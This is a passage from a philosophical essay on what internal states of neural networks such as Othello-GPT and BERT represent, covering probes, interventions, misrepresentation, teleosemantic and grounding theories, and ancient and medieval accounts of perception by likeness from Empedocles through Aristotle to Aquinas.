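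A more practical safeguard is to fix the map before looking at its effect on the output. Distributed alignment search trains φ to produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, so φ can learn to use any available route, including an idle pathway. In the Othello experiments, researchers trained the probes only to report the board, then used the network's moves as an independent test. Both procedures use the same kind of intervention, but in the second the map has much less opportunity to perform the computation attributed to the network. Running the procedure on an untrained network is a useful check in either case. These safeguards don't remove the dilemma in principle, and Sutter and colleagues themselves recommend deciding case by case. But fixing the map first makes their theorem a much smaller threat to the findings on Othello-GPT than to a high score from a flexible map trained on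 the outputs.

### Use in one task and in others

Successful interventions show that the network uses a state for the output the researchers measured, but not that the information is available for anything else. Deng and colleagues found such a gap in geometry, where some problems require drawing an extra line on the figure. They subtracted the models' states for the original figures from those for the same figures with the extra line, then added the resulting vector to the models' states.

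The vector raised the scores of words for geometric relations, such as "parallel" and "perpendicular", but not of words for the steps one would take, such as "connect" and "extend". It also did little to help the models solve the problems. Gemma3-27B, the best of the three models in this test, gained only 1.6% in accuracy, and the models explicitly drew an extra line in at most 15.3% of cases. The information seems to have been available for describing the figure but not for solving the problem, although the vector may have captured only how a figure with an extra line looks, not why someone would draw the line.

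Othello-GPT can't show such a gap because it has only one task, but language models can, and it would be easy to look for one in subject-verb agreement. A researcher could edit the state that carries the subject's number, then measure the verb, the pronoun in the next sentence ("it" or "they"), and the model's answer when asked whether the subject is singular or plural. If only the verb changed, the network would be using that state for agreement but relying on something else for the pronoun and the answer.

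## Error, and what fixes the content of a state

Editing a neuron's activity can show that a network uses the neuron to choose between "are" and "is", but not what the activity represents. Until we know what it represents, we can't say when it is wrong. The neuron from the discussion of mutual information was active for 450 of 500 plural subjects and 50 of 500 singular ones. If its activity represents the subject as plural, the 50 activations on singular subjects are errors.

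Correlation alone doesn't support this verdict. The neuron carries 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number, but a full bit about whether the sentence is one of the 500 that activate it. If a state represented whatever it correlated with most closely, the neuron would represent this second property and would never be wrong. We can construct such a property for any state that depends only on the input. If a state instead represented everything it correlated with strongly enough, the neuron would represent both properties. An activation on a singular subject would then be wrong about the subject's number but right about the sentence being one of the 500, and there would be no reason to give the first more weight.

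A state that can't misrepresent the input can't explain the network's mistakes. Harding therefore requires that misrepresentation be possible, since people study language models partly to find out why they fail. Misrepresenting a property is also different from not representing it. A neuron whose activity is unrelated to number, for example, doesn't represent number, but it doesn't misrepresent it either.

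Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation, arguing that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who reads a correct map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who keeps to the highways will arrive even if the rest of the map is wrong. The point about accuracy is true, but both cases rely on the difference between an accurate map and an inaccurate one, so they hardly show that a map need not be capable of error. Yetman also points out that knowledge represents things and cannot be false. But what someone knows would have been false if the facts had been different, and the criterion requires only that error be possible in principle.

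### A wrong state or a right state mishandled

When a model writes "The keys to the cabinet is", further measurements can show whether a state was wrong or later layers mishandled a correct one. Suppose that a network has a neuron s for the subject and a neuron n for the last noun, each normally 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Later layers compute 2s + n and pick "are" if the result is above zero. The subject normally decides the verb, because 2 outweighs 1. The network could still pick "is" in two ways:

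| | s is wrong | s is right but outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject neuron s | −1 | 1 |
| Last-noun neuron n | −1 | −3 |
| Score 2s + n | −3 ("is") | −1 ("is") |
| Score with s set to 1 | 1 ("are") | −1 ("is") |
| Score with n set to 0 | −2 ("is") | 2 ("are") |

The verb is the same in both cases, but three measurements distinguish them. A probe on s outputs "singular" if s was wrong and "plural" if s was right. Setting s to its usual value for plurals corrects the verb only if s was wrong, and removing the last noun's influence corrects it only if s was right. The researcher has to train the probe on sentences in which the subject and the last noun often differ in number. Otherwise the probe may respond to n as well as s and output "singular" in both cases.

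When a transformer processes "the keys to the cabinet", its state at "keys" may correctly represent the subject as plural while its state at "cabinet" misrepresents it as singular, because attention brought in the number of the wrong noun. To find where the error enters, a researcher can probe the state at each layer and position and correct these states one at a time.

Probes also make mistakes. Suppose a model picks the wrong verb in 2% of sentences, and half of these failures come from a wrong state. Suppose also that wrong states occur nowhere else, and that the probe misreads 5% of all states. Then across all sentences, only about 16% of the probe's disagreements with the true grammatical number come from a wrong state, compared with 95% among sentences with a wrong verb. So it makes sense to look for misrepresentation among the system's failures, as Harding recommends.

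### Harding's test

Harding turns misrepresentation into a test by asking what would happen if we corrected the state. Let h be the state, p the true probabilities of the labels (here, all on "plural"), and g a probe's prediction. An edit a moves the state towards the truth if

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

for every accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read the state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the truth is certain, it equals −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the true label. An edit that raises the probe's probability for "plural" from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore lowers D from 3.32 bits to 0.15.

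The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties, such as tense, almost unchanged. If the output then improves as expected, the state misrepresented the property. For "John danced waltzes across the room", a researcher would edit the state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gave a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, that would support the explanation that it had represented "waltzes" as a verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", a shift of probability from "is" to "are" would be an expected improvement. A shift from "is" to "was" would instead suggest that the edit had changed how the state represents tense.

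No experiment can check every probe and every other property, and Harding presents the test as an ideal that experiments approximate. Researchers can train several probes for each property and compare the side effects of their edit with those of random edits of the same size. They can also correct a state by gradient descent, as in the first Othello-GPT experiments, while penalizing every change in the other probes' predictions.

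Patching in a state from another sentence is less suitable. It shows what would have happened if the network had been in that state, which is a correction only if the state was itself correct. A researcher who assumes that the state was correct can't use the patch to establish that it was.

The test can count a correct state as a misrepresentation. In the invented network, suppose that s is right but outweighed, and that a probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.90 when s is 1 and 0.99 when s is 2. Changing s from 1 to 2 moves the probe's output closer to the truth and raises the score from −1 to 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, so the network now picks "are". Under the definition, the original state therefore misrepresented the subject, although it coded "plural" as it normally does. This happens because the definition counts any shortfall from certainty as a possible misrepresentation. To distinguish misrepresentation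 from a correct state being outweighed, we should also require that the probes favoured the wrong label before the edit and that the corrected value occurs on sentences the network handles well.

### Errors that an experimenter induces

A researcher can also make a correct state incorrect by editing it, but a change in the network's output isn't enough to show that this has happened. If s is 1 for "The keys to the cabinet" and setting it to −1 makes the network write "is", the result shows only that the state affects the verb. The edited state could mean "the subject is singular", which would be false, or it could work more like an instruction to write a singular verb, which would be neither true nor false of the sentence.

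An error induced by editing a state is better evidence of the state's content when we can predict many separate effects from that content. Edits to Othello-GPT's internal board had many effects on the moves it predicted, and reading the edited state as "This disc is black" explains them much better than reading it as an instruction to play a particular move. When an edit changes only one verb, many more interpretations of the state remain possible.

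Correcting a naturally occurring error shows, as inducing one can't, that the state sometimes goes wrong by itself and that this is why the network fails. The correction still doesn't determine the state's content, because the researcher chose which property to correct. In ordinary test sentences, an edit that corrects "the subject is plural" also corrects "a careful writer would use a plural verb here".

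### Fodor's disjunction problem

Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state in someone's brain, but in poor light a horse causes it too. We want to say that the state represents a dog and that the horse caused an error. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one might equally well represent "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there was no error. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, raised this difficulty for purely causal theories of representation, and Landau and Keren (2026) apply it to neural networks in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

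Suppose that a neuron in a language model is active for "The keys to the cabinet", and consider three contents that it might have:

| Phrase | Plural subject | Plural subject or nearby plural noun | Word ending in "s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | yes | yes | yes |
| The children near the door | yes | yes | no |
| The bus near the door | no | no | yes |
| The key to the cabinets | no | yes | yes |

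The original phrase fits all three. If the neuron is also active for "the children" and inactive for "the bus", it isn't tracking words that end in "s". But suppose it is also active for "The key to the cabinets", and the model then writes "are". If the neuron represents plural subjects, its activation is wrong, but if it represents plural subjects or nearby plural nouns, its activation is correct and the error arises in later layers, where the verb is selected.

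More recordings of the same kind won't settle what the neuron represents, because we can build a disjunction from its activity and extend it to cover every new case. The recordings can rule out the spelling, though, because that hypothesis predicts different activity.

Landau and Keren note that a dog affects the brain through the light it reflects and the image on the retina, so a causal theory must also explain why the state represents the dog instead of the light or the image. Similarly, some real keys may have led someone to write "The keys to the cabinet", which became tokens and then vectors. The neuron could represent the keys, the phrase or the tokens.

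Unusual nouns help to separate some of these contents. "The scissors" takes "are" although it may describe a single object, and "the furniture" takes "is" although it may describe many. A neuron that is active for "scissors" and inactive for "furniture" tracks grammatical number rather than the number of objects. It is harder to determine what other states represent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat it as open whether language models represent causal facts about real things or only the grammar of words and which words occur together.

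In Othello-GPT, the list of moves determines the board, so any state that correlates with a feature of the board correlates just as well with a complicated feature of the list. The network also learned from randomly generated games, which nobody had played on a physical board. We therefore can't use correlation to determine whether its states are about boards or about lists of moves.

### Training in the place of natural selection

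Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tie content to function. A heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because pumping is why hearts survived. Likewise, on their view, a state represents the condition it has the function of indicating, or of enabling the system to respond to. The state is in error when it occurs without that condition. Training could give a neural network's states such functions, since it adjusts the weights according to how well the network performs.

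Suppose that without a certain neuron a model gives "are" and "is" a probability of one half each, and that the neuron's activation raises "are" to 0.8. For a plural subject, the loss on the verb falls from 1 bit to 0.32, a saving of 0.68. For "The key to the cabinets", it rises from 1 bit to 2.32, a cost of 1.32. If 95% of the activations are on plural subjects, the average saving per activation is

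0.95 × 0.68 − 0.05 × 1.32 = 0.58 bits.

Training keeps the neuron because it is active on plural subjects, even though it is also active on nearby plural nouns. The theory therefore gives a non-arbitrary reason to say that the neuron represents plural subjects and that an activation on "The key to the cabinets" is an error.

Whether the state represents a plural subject or a plural last noun depends on the training data. If the last noun were the subject in every training sentence, responding to plural subjects would reduce the loss exactly as much as responding to plural last nouns, so the training history would not settle which one the state represents. Harding allows that when properties occur together in training, it may be indeterminate which of them a state represents.

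Language models raise a further problem because their first stage of training rewards them for predicting what people wrote, including mistakes. If writers put "are" after "The key to the cabinets" in 10% of cases, the loss is lowest when the model gives "are" a probability of 0.1. A neuron that detected the conditions under which writers make this mistake would help the model predict it. The theory still assigns this neuron a content, though it may not be the one a linguist expects. The neuron's function would be to indicate that the writer is likely to use a plural verb, so its activity before an ungrammatical "are" would not be an error.

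Gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of selecting among many, but this is a less serious problem, because functions can come from individual development as well as from evolution. Harding notes that whole models also undergo a kind of selection, since people soon stop using the less successful ones. However, a state's survival through training doesn't prove that it was useful. States that can be decoded but make no difference to the output may just be by-products.

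Researchers who have saved copies of a network from successive stages of training can often check this by disabling the neuron in each copy and seeing which predictions get worse. Biologists rarely have a comparable record of how an animal's brain evolved. However, modern language models usually go through a later training stage with a different objective, so a state that first helped the model predict text may have acquired another function.

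### Content from downstream use

Some theories start from how the rest of the system uses a state. On Millikan's view, the parts that use a state matter more to its content than the parts that produce it. In the agreement example, later layers use the neuron to make a plural verb more likely. That helps only if the subject is plural, so the neuron represents that the subject is plural, whatever else activates it. Nearby plural nouns aren't part of the content, because they don't make "are" correct.

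The same reasoning works for "plural verb required", since this too is true whenever a plural verb helps. A single use rarely determines a single content, but additional uses narrow the choice. If later layers also used the neuron to answer "How many objects are there?", the phrase "the scissors" would distinguish grammatical number from the number of objects, because it takes the verb "are" even when the right answer is "one".

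Nicholas Shea's account combines use with history. As Harding summarises it, a state represents a property if its correlation with the property helps explain how the system performs a task, provided that the system performs the task robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised this performance.

"Plural subject" explains a model's successes better than "plural subject or nearby plural noun" does. Suppose that a model picks the correct verb in 980 of 1,000 sentences, 50 of which have a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb. If it wrote "are" whenever there was a plural subject or a nearby plural noun, it would fail on those 50 and get at most 950 right, so the disjunction can't explain all 980 successes. Adding the 20 failures to the content by hand, as "plural subject, or one of these 20 sentences", would fit the model's behaviour perfectly but wouldn't explain any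 more successes.

Yetman objects to tying content to success. The driver who reads the map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map of Toronto, although using it that way reliably leads to failure. This is convincing for maps, because mapmakers and other drivers have established how to read one. A neuron inside a network is read only by later layers. If those layers had always treated s = 1 as a sign of a singular subject, there would be little reason to insist that it meant "plural". The objection is stronger when one part of a network keeps using a state as before and another part begins to misread it.

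The choice of task is harder to settle. Harding stipulates the task and makes claims about representation relative to it. Yetman replies that having a map of Toronto should explain how someone gets around the whole city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This suggests that researchers should test a language model's state in as many tasks as possible. But different tasks may support different contents, so one content may not explain the model's behavior in all of them.

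### A network whose weights arose by chance

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact physical duplicate of a man. This "Swampman" has no evolutionary or personal history, so if content requires history, none of his states represent anything.

The same could happen with a neural network if someone filled a file with random bits and happened to produce exactly the weights of Pythia-70M. If each of the 70 million weights takes 16 bits, the chance of this is 2 to the power of −1.12 billion, but it isn't impossible. This network would predict "are" and "is" with the same probabilities as the trained one, and every probe and intervention would give the same results.

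On a strictly historical theory, the trained network's states represent number and the chance network's do not. When both write "The keys to the cabinet is", only a state in the trained network could be in error. The states of an ordinary copy of the trained network would presumably keep their content, because the copy results from the same training. Two identical files on one disk could then hold networks that differ in whether their states represent anything.

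Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled contents. As Landau and Keren explain, he thinks Swampman's states can acquire contents as it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable ways of succeeding. The chance network could acquire contents this way if we trained it further. If its weights stayed the same, it would have to acquire them some other way, for example because people kept using it for its good output. Its states would then begin to represent number without any change in the network.

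Whether this is acceptable depends on what we want content to explain. If we want it to explain why the network writes "are" now, history seems irrelevant, because the chance network writes "are" by the same steps. But history is essential to explaining why the network has a neuron that separates plural from singular subjects. Training produced that neuron because it reduced the loss, and no such explanation exists for the chance network. Interpretability experiments mostly address the first kind of explanation, and their results don't depend on a network's origin.

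Real networks with random weights are much less puzzling. Experiments on ELMo showed that a probe can read parts of speech from untrained layers, but nothing downstream uses that information to do anything well. Such states represent parts of speech only on the view that carrying information is enough, not on accounts based on history, use or success. Sometimes a direction that happens to carry information at the start of training becomes useful later. On Shea's account, it could acquire content once training had made later layers rely on it.

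### How a first representation could arise

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a system could come to have representations at all. A representation here is a state that is directed at something, that later processing uses according to what it is about, and that can misrepresent by the standards of the system's own organisation, not just an observer's. Wu argues that function-based theories can't explain how the first such state arises, because they apply to states that already guide the rest of the system in the right way, and that organisation is what needs explaining.

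Wu argues that these theories stop at the very thing they are meant to explain, as if someone had invoked genetic replication to explain the first replicator. This is a reply to the possible defense that every explanation has to stop somewhere.

Training offers a simple case in which to examine this. Let x be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. A neuron computes ux, and the output computes wux, where u and w are weights. The model gives the correct verb the probability

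1 / (1 + e^(−uw)).

If both weights start at 0.1, the model is initially barely better than chance. Each step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, adds w/(1 + e^(uw)) to u and u/(1 + e^(uw)) to w. After ten steps both weights are about 1.73, and the model gives the correct verb a probability of 95%. At the start, the neuron varies only slightly with number, and the output depends only slightly on the neuron. Each dependence strengthens the other, without any part of the network first having to treat the neuron as a representation.

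Wu would presumably accept that this explains how a statistical code arises but deny that it explains why the code counts as a representation. The hardest requirement to meet is that an error be a failure by the standards of the system's own organisation. A separate program computes the loss, and once training ends, nothing in this network detects that a verb was wrong. But someone who wants to explain subject–verb agreement can reasonably do without such a demanding requirement. The example meets a weaker requirement, since training established the neuron's role because of the cases in which it was right.

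Wu does not claim to show that language models lack representations in the stricter sense. The paper cites evaluations from 2023 and 2024, on older models, in which models did worse when a problem's content no longer fit common associations, although its logical structure was the same. Even if we accept the results, they are ambiguous in the same way as the error "The keys to the cabinet is". A model may fail because it has no suitable state, because the state is wrong, or because an association outweighs a correct state in later layers.

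### Content as an explanatory gloss

On the view of Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, as Wu describes it, content is what theorists attribute to a system's states to explain the system, not an intrinsic property of those states. Neural networks are a good case for this view because we can know every step of their computation. In the invented network, 2s + n completely determines the verb. Saying that s means "plural subject" explains why this calculation is a way of getting English verbs right, but it doesn't identify another cause.

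The view handles the earlier puzzles. A linguist may describe a neuron as representing plural subjects, because this connects its activity to grammar. An engineer trying to predict the model's mistakes may prefer "plural subject or nearby plural noun". Neither description has to be the neuron's one true content. We can describe the chance network and the trained network in the same way, because they perform the same computation and we use them for the same purpose.

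The computation still rules out many descriptions of a state. "Word ending in 's'" is a bad description of a neuron that is active for "children" and inactive for "bus". The hypothesis that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb predicts the result of an intervention, so the intervention may refute it. Wu points out that Egan's view also leaves open what makes a physical system suitable for this kind of description.

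We can't use most interpretability experiments to decide between Egan's view and the others. The experiments show which descriptions help us predict and change what a network does, and all sides can accept those results. The sides disagree about how to choose between two descriptions that do this equally well. Dretske, Millikan and Shea can appeal to facts about training or success, while Egan holds that the choice depends on what we want to explain.

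### The text or the world

Function and success can connect a state to the world only if the world affects what counts as success. The issue goes back to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese could get from each word only to other words, never to what the words stand for.

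Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same problem for networks that compute with vectors. They distinguish five things that people call grounding (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argue that the central one is referential grounding, the connection between a state and what it is about. They propose that some language models have this connection through the right causal and historical relations to the world. Their main examples are models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

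Suppose a model has a state that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge and helps the model name the bridge's colour. In the first stage of training, success means predicting the text, so if most writers wrongly called the bridge gold, the model would do better by predicting "gold". If people who have seen the bridge then correct such answers, success begins to depend on the bridge's real colour. The state's role in that success is a reason to say that the state is about the bridge.

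This argument doesn't require the model to have visual input. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. Training a model to match captions with pictures rewards it for relating two kinds of data, and that can again be a standard of success that doesn't depend on the things in the pictures.

But human feedback rewards what people accept, which isn't always true. If the judges also believed that the bridge was gold, they would reinforce the error. The state could then represent either the bridge's colour or what judges believe about it, which is the disjunction problem again. One could reply, along Shea's lines, that the judges' approval usually depends on the facts, so the facts help explain the model's success. This reply is stronger on topics the judges can check, and stronger still where success doesn't depend on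 anyone's opinion, as when a model is rewarded for writing a program that runs correctly.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models (2023)* asks what successful grounding would achieve if it isn't evidence of understanding, a question that Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside. Part of the answer is that grounding determines what would make a state wrong. A state that is only about texts is correct when it reflects what writers say about a bridge, whereas a state about the bridge itself can be wrong even when every writer agrees with it. This difference matters to anyone who wants to use a model's states to detect false claims, whether or not the model understands anything.

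*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) defends the opposite view of models trained only on text. It treats truth and reference in these models as parts of linguistic practice, not as relations to things outside language, and finds at most two points of contact with the world, the training texts and human feedback. The disagreement is partly about how far such indirect contact can connect a model's states to the world. People also learn about most distant places from what others say and write, and we usually take their thoughts to be about the places, not the sentences. But unlike a model trained only on text, people also interact with the world in other ways, which helps connect their words to it.

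The answer may differ between states in the same model. Feedback on factual questions could connect one state to the Golden Gate Bridge itself, while another state still represents only grammatical number. That would not be a defect in the second state, because an English verb agrees with a noun phrase in the text.

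## Perception by likeness in ancient and medieval philosophy

Modern philosophers have proposed that causes, history or use tie a state to the thing it represents. Many ancient philosophers held instead that a perceiver knows an object by being or becoming similar to it. No vector is red, so a neural network cannot represent red by literally sharing the color. But scholars still disagree about what kind of likeness Aristotle meant, and on one interpretation a short list of numbers could have it.

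### Like by like, or by contrary

Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil and successor, opened his treatise *On the Senses* by dividing earlier theories into two groups. Some philosophers held that we perceive an object by something in us that is like it, and others that we perceive it by something in us that is contrary to it. Anaxagoras, who held the second view, argued from touch. Water exactly as warm as your hand feels neither warm nor cold, so the hand seems to detect only what differs from it.

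Empedocles, who lived in Sicily in the fifth century BC, is the main example of a philosopher who explained perception by likeness. He thought that we perceive earth by the earth in us, water by the water and fire by the fire. In his account, objects give off fine streams of matter, which enter passages in the sense organs. We perceive an object when its stream fits the passage and meets the same element inside. The eye, for example, contains fire for seeing bright things and water for seeing dark ones.

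In *Theophrastus and the Greek Physiological Psychology before Aristotle*, Stratton (1917) collects Theophrastus's objections to such mechanisms. Streams of matter can't explain touch or taste. If smelling depended on them, strongly scented things would waste away, but some last very well. It is hard to see how roughness or smoothness could fit into a passage. Someone whose ears are ringing hears worse, although their ears are already full of sound.

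Theophrastus also objected to any theory that explains perception by likeness alone. Likeness is symmetric, so if the fire in my eye is like the fire in the hearth, the fire in the hearth is equally like the fire in my eye. Such a theory doesn't explain why I see the hearth and the hearth doesn't see me. Any two similar things should perceive each other, and the fire in the eye, being like itself, should perceive itself even in the dark.

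A copy inside the perceiver may not even help explain perception. Empedocles held that the ear contains something like a bell, which sounds when an outer sound arrives. Theophrastus, quoted in Caston's *The Spirit and the Letter* (2005), asked how we hear the bell. If we need another bell to hear it, the explanation never ends, and if we don't, we could presumably have heard the outer sound without a bell too.

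### The puzzle Aristotle inherited

Aristotle accused philosophers who held that we perceive like by like of contradicting themselves. They believed, as most people did, that like cannot act on like. For example, a hot stone warms cold water but does not warm water that is already as hot as the stone. They also believed that to perceive an object is to be acted on by it. But if we perceive like by like, then like must act on like, which they denied.

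Aristotle resolves the dispute in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*) II.5 by arguing that each side is right about a different stage. The perceiver is unlike the object while the object is acting on it, and like the object afterwards. In his terms, what can perceive is potentially what the object already is actually. This also explains why the senses don't perceive themselves. An eye needs an actual colour to act on it, just as dry wood needs an actual fire to set it alight.

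The solution works well for heating water. Water at 20 degrees on a plate at 90 degrees warms until it reaches the plate's temperature, and then the plate stops heating it. But you can look at a ripe tomato for a minute and see red the whole time. If seeing red requires both likeness and the tomato's continued action on your eye, your eye must already be like the tomato and yet still be unlike it for the tomato to act on it.

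Aristotle seems to have noticed the difficulty, because he went on to distinguish two kinds of change. Learning grammar replaces ignorance with knowledge, whereas using grammar one already knows preserves that knowledge. He classed perceiving with the use of knowledge and said we should call it either no alteration at all or a different kind of alteration, but he did not say what happens in the eye when we see.

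### Form without matter

In *De Anima* II.12, Aristotle says that a sense is what can receive the forms of perceptible things without their matter, as wax receives the design of a signet ring without the iron or gold. Similarly, what has a colour, a flavour or a sound acts on the sense "in accordance with its *logos*", a word that can mean an account, a form or a ratio.

Caston points out that the obvious interpretation of "without the matter", that the wax takes on the ring's shape but not its metal, can't explain what makes perception special, because every ordinary change of quality is like that. An electric stove makes water hot without making it metallic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* (2000) gives the example of a clove of garlic, which can pass its smell to a block of tofu in the same refrigerator and can also act on an animal's nose. The tofu takes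 on the smell, but only the animal perceives it. An interpretation of "without the matter" should account for that difference.

### Four readings

Richard Sorabji proposed the most literal reading in a 1974 footnote. On this reading, when you see violet, the jelly in your eye becomes violet, and an observer could in principle see that it had. In Sorabji's view, the jelly borrows the colour, as the sea does from the sky, without acquiring the mixture of elements that makes a flower violet. But the jelly is still violet in the same sense as the flower, and Caston treats this as the essential claim of any literal reading.

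Myles Burnyeat read Aristotle as holding that the eye undergoes no material change when someone sees. The eye must be healthy and its pupil clear, but seeing red is just becoming aware of red, with no underlying physical process. Burnyeat thought that nobody today can believe that matter has such a basic power of awareness, and concluded that we should reject Aristotle's theory.

Caston rejects both. Against Burnyeat he cites Aristotle's explanation of why some people see badly at night. On this account, visible things act on the moisture in the eye insofar as it is transparent, but they also move it. Daylight moves an eye too much if it has too little moisture, and an eye with too much moisture is hard to move in the dark. Caston also answers the argument from the two kinds of change. Aristotle compares the perceiver to a builder who starts to build, and a builder can't build without hammering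 and sawing. So perceiving may involve an ordinary alteration even though it isn't one itself.

Caston argues against Sorabji's literal reading by citing Aristotle's remark that the soul contains the form of the stone, not the stone itself. Aristotle was rejecting theories that put a copy of every known thing inside the knower. If the literal reading were true, Caston says, the heart (Aristotle's central organ of sense) would change colour as we looked around, smell of coffee when we smelled coffee, and echo with every lecture we heard.

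Caston's own reading starts from Aristotle's theory that each colour is a proportion of white to black, and each flavour a proportion of sweet to bitter. An organ can take on the same proportion in another pair of contraries, such as hot and cold or viscous and runny. If a certain grey were three parts white to two parts black, the eye would receive it by becoming three parts viscous to two parts runny, and no part of the eye would be grey. Caston calls this transduction. On his general definition, something receives a quality F without the matter when it receives F by receiving a related quality G in the ordinary way. Wax, for example, receives the owner's seal by taking on the ring's contours, without becoming a second ring.

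Caston attributes to Aristotle the view that sense organs work by proportions. Aristotle does not say this himself, and Caston infers it partly from Aristotle's account of memory. Aristotle holds that we can think of large and distant things, although everything inside us is small, because changes in the body have the same proportions as those things. Caston compares these changes to the groove of a phonograph record, which keeps the proportions of the music but makes no sound by itself.

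In 2025 Robert Roreitner proposed a fourth reading, on which the form that a perceiver receives remains the object's. The other readings all assume that the perceiver acquires the form as its own, whether in the same matter, in different matter or in no matter. On Roreitner's reading, when I feel the heat of a cup, the heat is present in me as the cup's heat, for as long as the cup acts on me. I receive the form "without the matter" in the sense that the matter to which it belongs stays outside me. The sealed letter likewise carries the owner's golden seal wherever it goes, which is why it has the owner's authority.

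Roreitner also suggests a mechanism. A sense organ has a neutral state between extremes, and Aristotle calls the sense a kind of mean. The object pushes the organ away from this state, and the soul pushes back equally, so the organ stays where it was. The size and direction of the soul's push measure the object. Similarly, the weights needed to level a pair of scales show how heavy the load is, even though the beam ends up where it started.

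### White and black at once

Aristotle raised a problem that can test these readings. To tell white from black, we must be aware of both at the same time and with a single faculty. If I saw only the white and you saw only the black, neither of us would notice the difference. But a faculty that became like both would have to be in two contrary states at once, and nothing can be both white and black all over at the same time.

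The problem is serious for the literal reading, though more so for the faculty that compares the colours than for the eye. An eye could be white in one place and black in another, but if the comparing faculty were divided this way, it would again be like two people who each see one colour. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, concluded that the senses do not receive qualities as matter does. He noted that eyes don't visibly turn white or black, and that where my line of sight to a white thing crosses yours to a black thing, the air takes on neither colour.

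Burnyeat's reading avoids the contradiction because awareness of white and awareness of black are not contraries, even though white and black are. However, any reading on which the perceiver doesn't literally become white or black can avoid it in the same way, so this would favour Burnyeat's reading only if the others failed.

The ratio reading has trouble here because it only replaces one pair of contraries, white and black, with another, viscous and runny. Suppose I look at two greys, one with three parts white to two parts black and the other with two parts white to three parts black. If the same part of the eye received both, it would have to be 60% viscous and 40% viscous at once. If the two influences mixed, that part would become half viscous and half runny, and I would see a third grey that isn't there. Defenders of the ratio reading therefore need separate parts of the organ for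 the two greys, and like defenders of the literal reading, they then have to explain how a single faculty compares them.

On Roreitner's reading, the white belongs to the snow and the black to the coal, so nothing has to be both white and black. This answers the logical problem, but the mechanism still needs separate parts. If snow pushes the organ one unit in one direction and coal pushes it one unit in the other, the pushes cancel, leaving nothing to push back against, as if I were looking at neither.

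According to Stratton, Theophrastus held that the same part of the tongue undergoes opposite effects at once when we taste bitter and sweet together. He seems, then, to have accepted what Alexander wanted to avoid. Aristotle's own answer was to compare the faculty to a point on a line, which is one point but can count as two, the end of one stretch and the beginning of the next. This suggests that a single thing can stand in two relations without having two contrary qualities. The idea is promising, but he doesn't say how a sense organ can stand in two relations this way.

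### Why plants get warm without feeling it

Right after the wax comparison, Aristotle asks why plants don't perceive, although they are alive and the sun can warm them. He answers that they have no mean, and no principle that can receive the forms of perceptible things, and are instead affected "with the matter".

A plant in the sun becomes literally warm but doesn't perceive warmth, so literally taking on a quality can't be sufficient for perceiving it. Sorabji can accept this, since his reading gives only a necessary condition, but he still has to explain how the plant differs from a hand that feels the warmth. Some literal readers say that plants only let in warm air, so that Aristotle's phrase "with the matter" means with bits of warm matter. Caston objects that this makes the warming of plants a strange exception among ordinary changes. It also leaves Aristotle's answer unexplained,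 because the warm air inside the plant warms it, so the plant still receives the form of heat.

Burnyeat can distinguish sharply between a plant, which really becomes warm, and an animal, which becomes aware of warmth. But if awareness is a basic power, nothing further explains why animals have it and plants don't. Later in *De Anima*, however, Aristotle connects plants' lack of perception with their being made of earth, which would be an odd thing to mention if no material process were involved.

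Caston answers that the plant receives the proportion of hot to cold in hot and cold themselves, whereas a sense organ receives it in another pair of qualities. Air that takes on the scent of lavender differs in the same way from a nose that smells it. This answer is weakest for heat, because Caston allows that the organ of touch may literally become hot or cold, and says that the best evidence for copies in perception comes from these qualities. If the organ does become hot, the hand and the leaf receive warmth in the same way, and something else must explain why only the hand feels it.

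On Roreitner's reading, a plant can receive heat only by making it its own. It has no neutral state to maintain, so the sun's heat becomes the plant's heat. This reading fits Aristotle's wording best. He says that plants can't receive the forms of perceptible things, and he doesn't repeat the qualification "without the matter". On the other readings, a plant obviously can receive such forms. But a thermostat, like a perceiving animal, resists outside heat by a measured amount, and few people think it feels warm. Roreitner answers that in an animal the soul directs the resistance towards telling objects apart, whereas in nutrition a similar process only keeps the body going. On this view, perception requires both the mechanism and a soul with the right goal.

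### Aquinas and the medieval theories

Medieval philosophers developed Aristotle's formula largely in response to the problem of contraries. They took from Avicenna, an eleventh-century Persian philosopher, the idea that the same form can exist in a thing in two ways. Redness exists with natural being in a red wall, and with intentional (or "spiritual") being in the eye of a person who sees red, without making the eye red. Thomas Aquinas described perception as a spiritual change in this sense. He thought sight involves only this kind of change in the organ, whereas a hand that feels heat also becomes warm.

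A form can exist without matter and still lack intentional being, as in Aquinas's example of one angel thinking of another. Both angels are immaterial, so the second angel's form exists without matter both in that angel and in the first angel's mind. The form has natural being in the second angel and intentional being in the first angel's mind, and it is a thought only in the first angel's mind.

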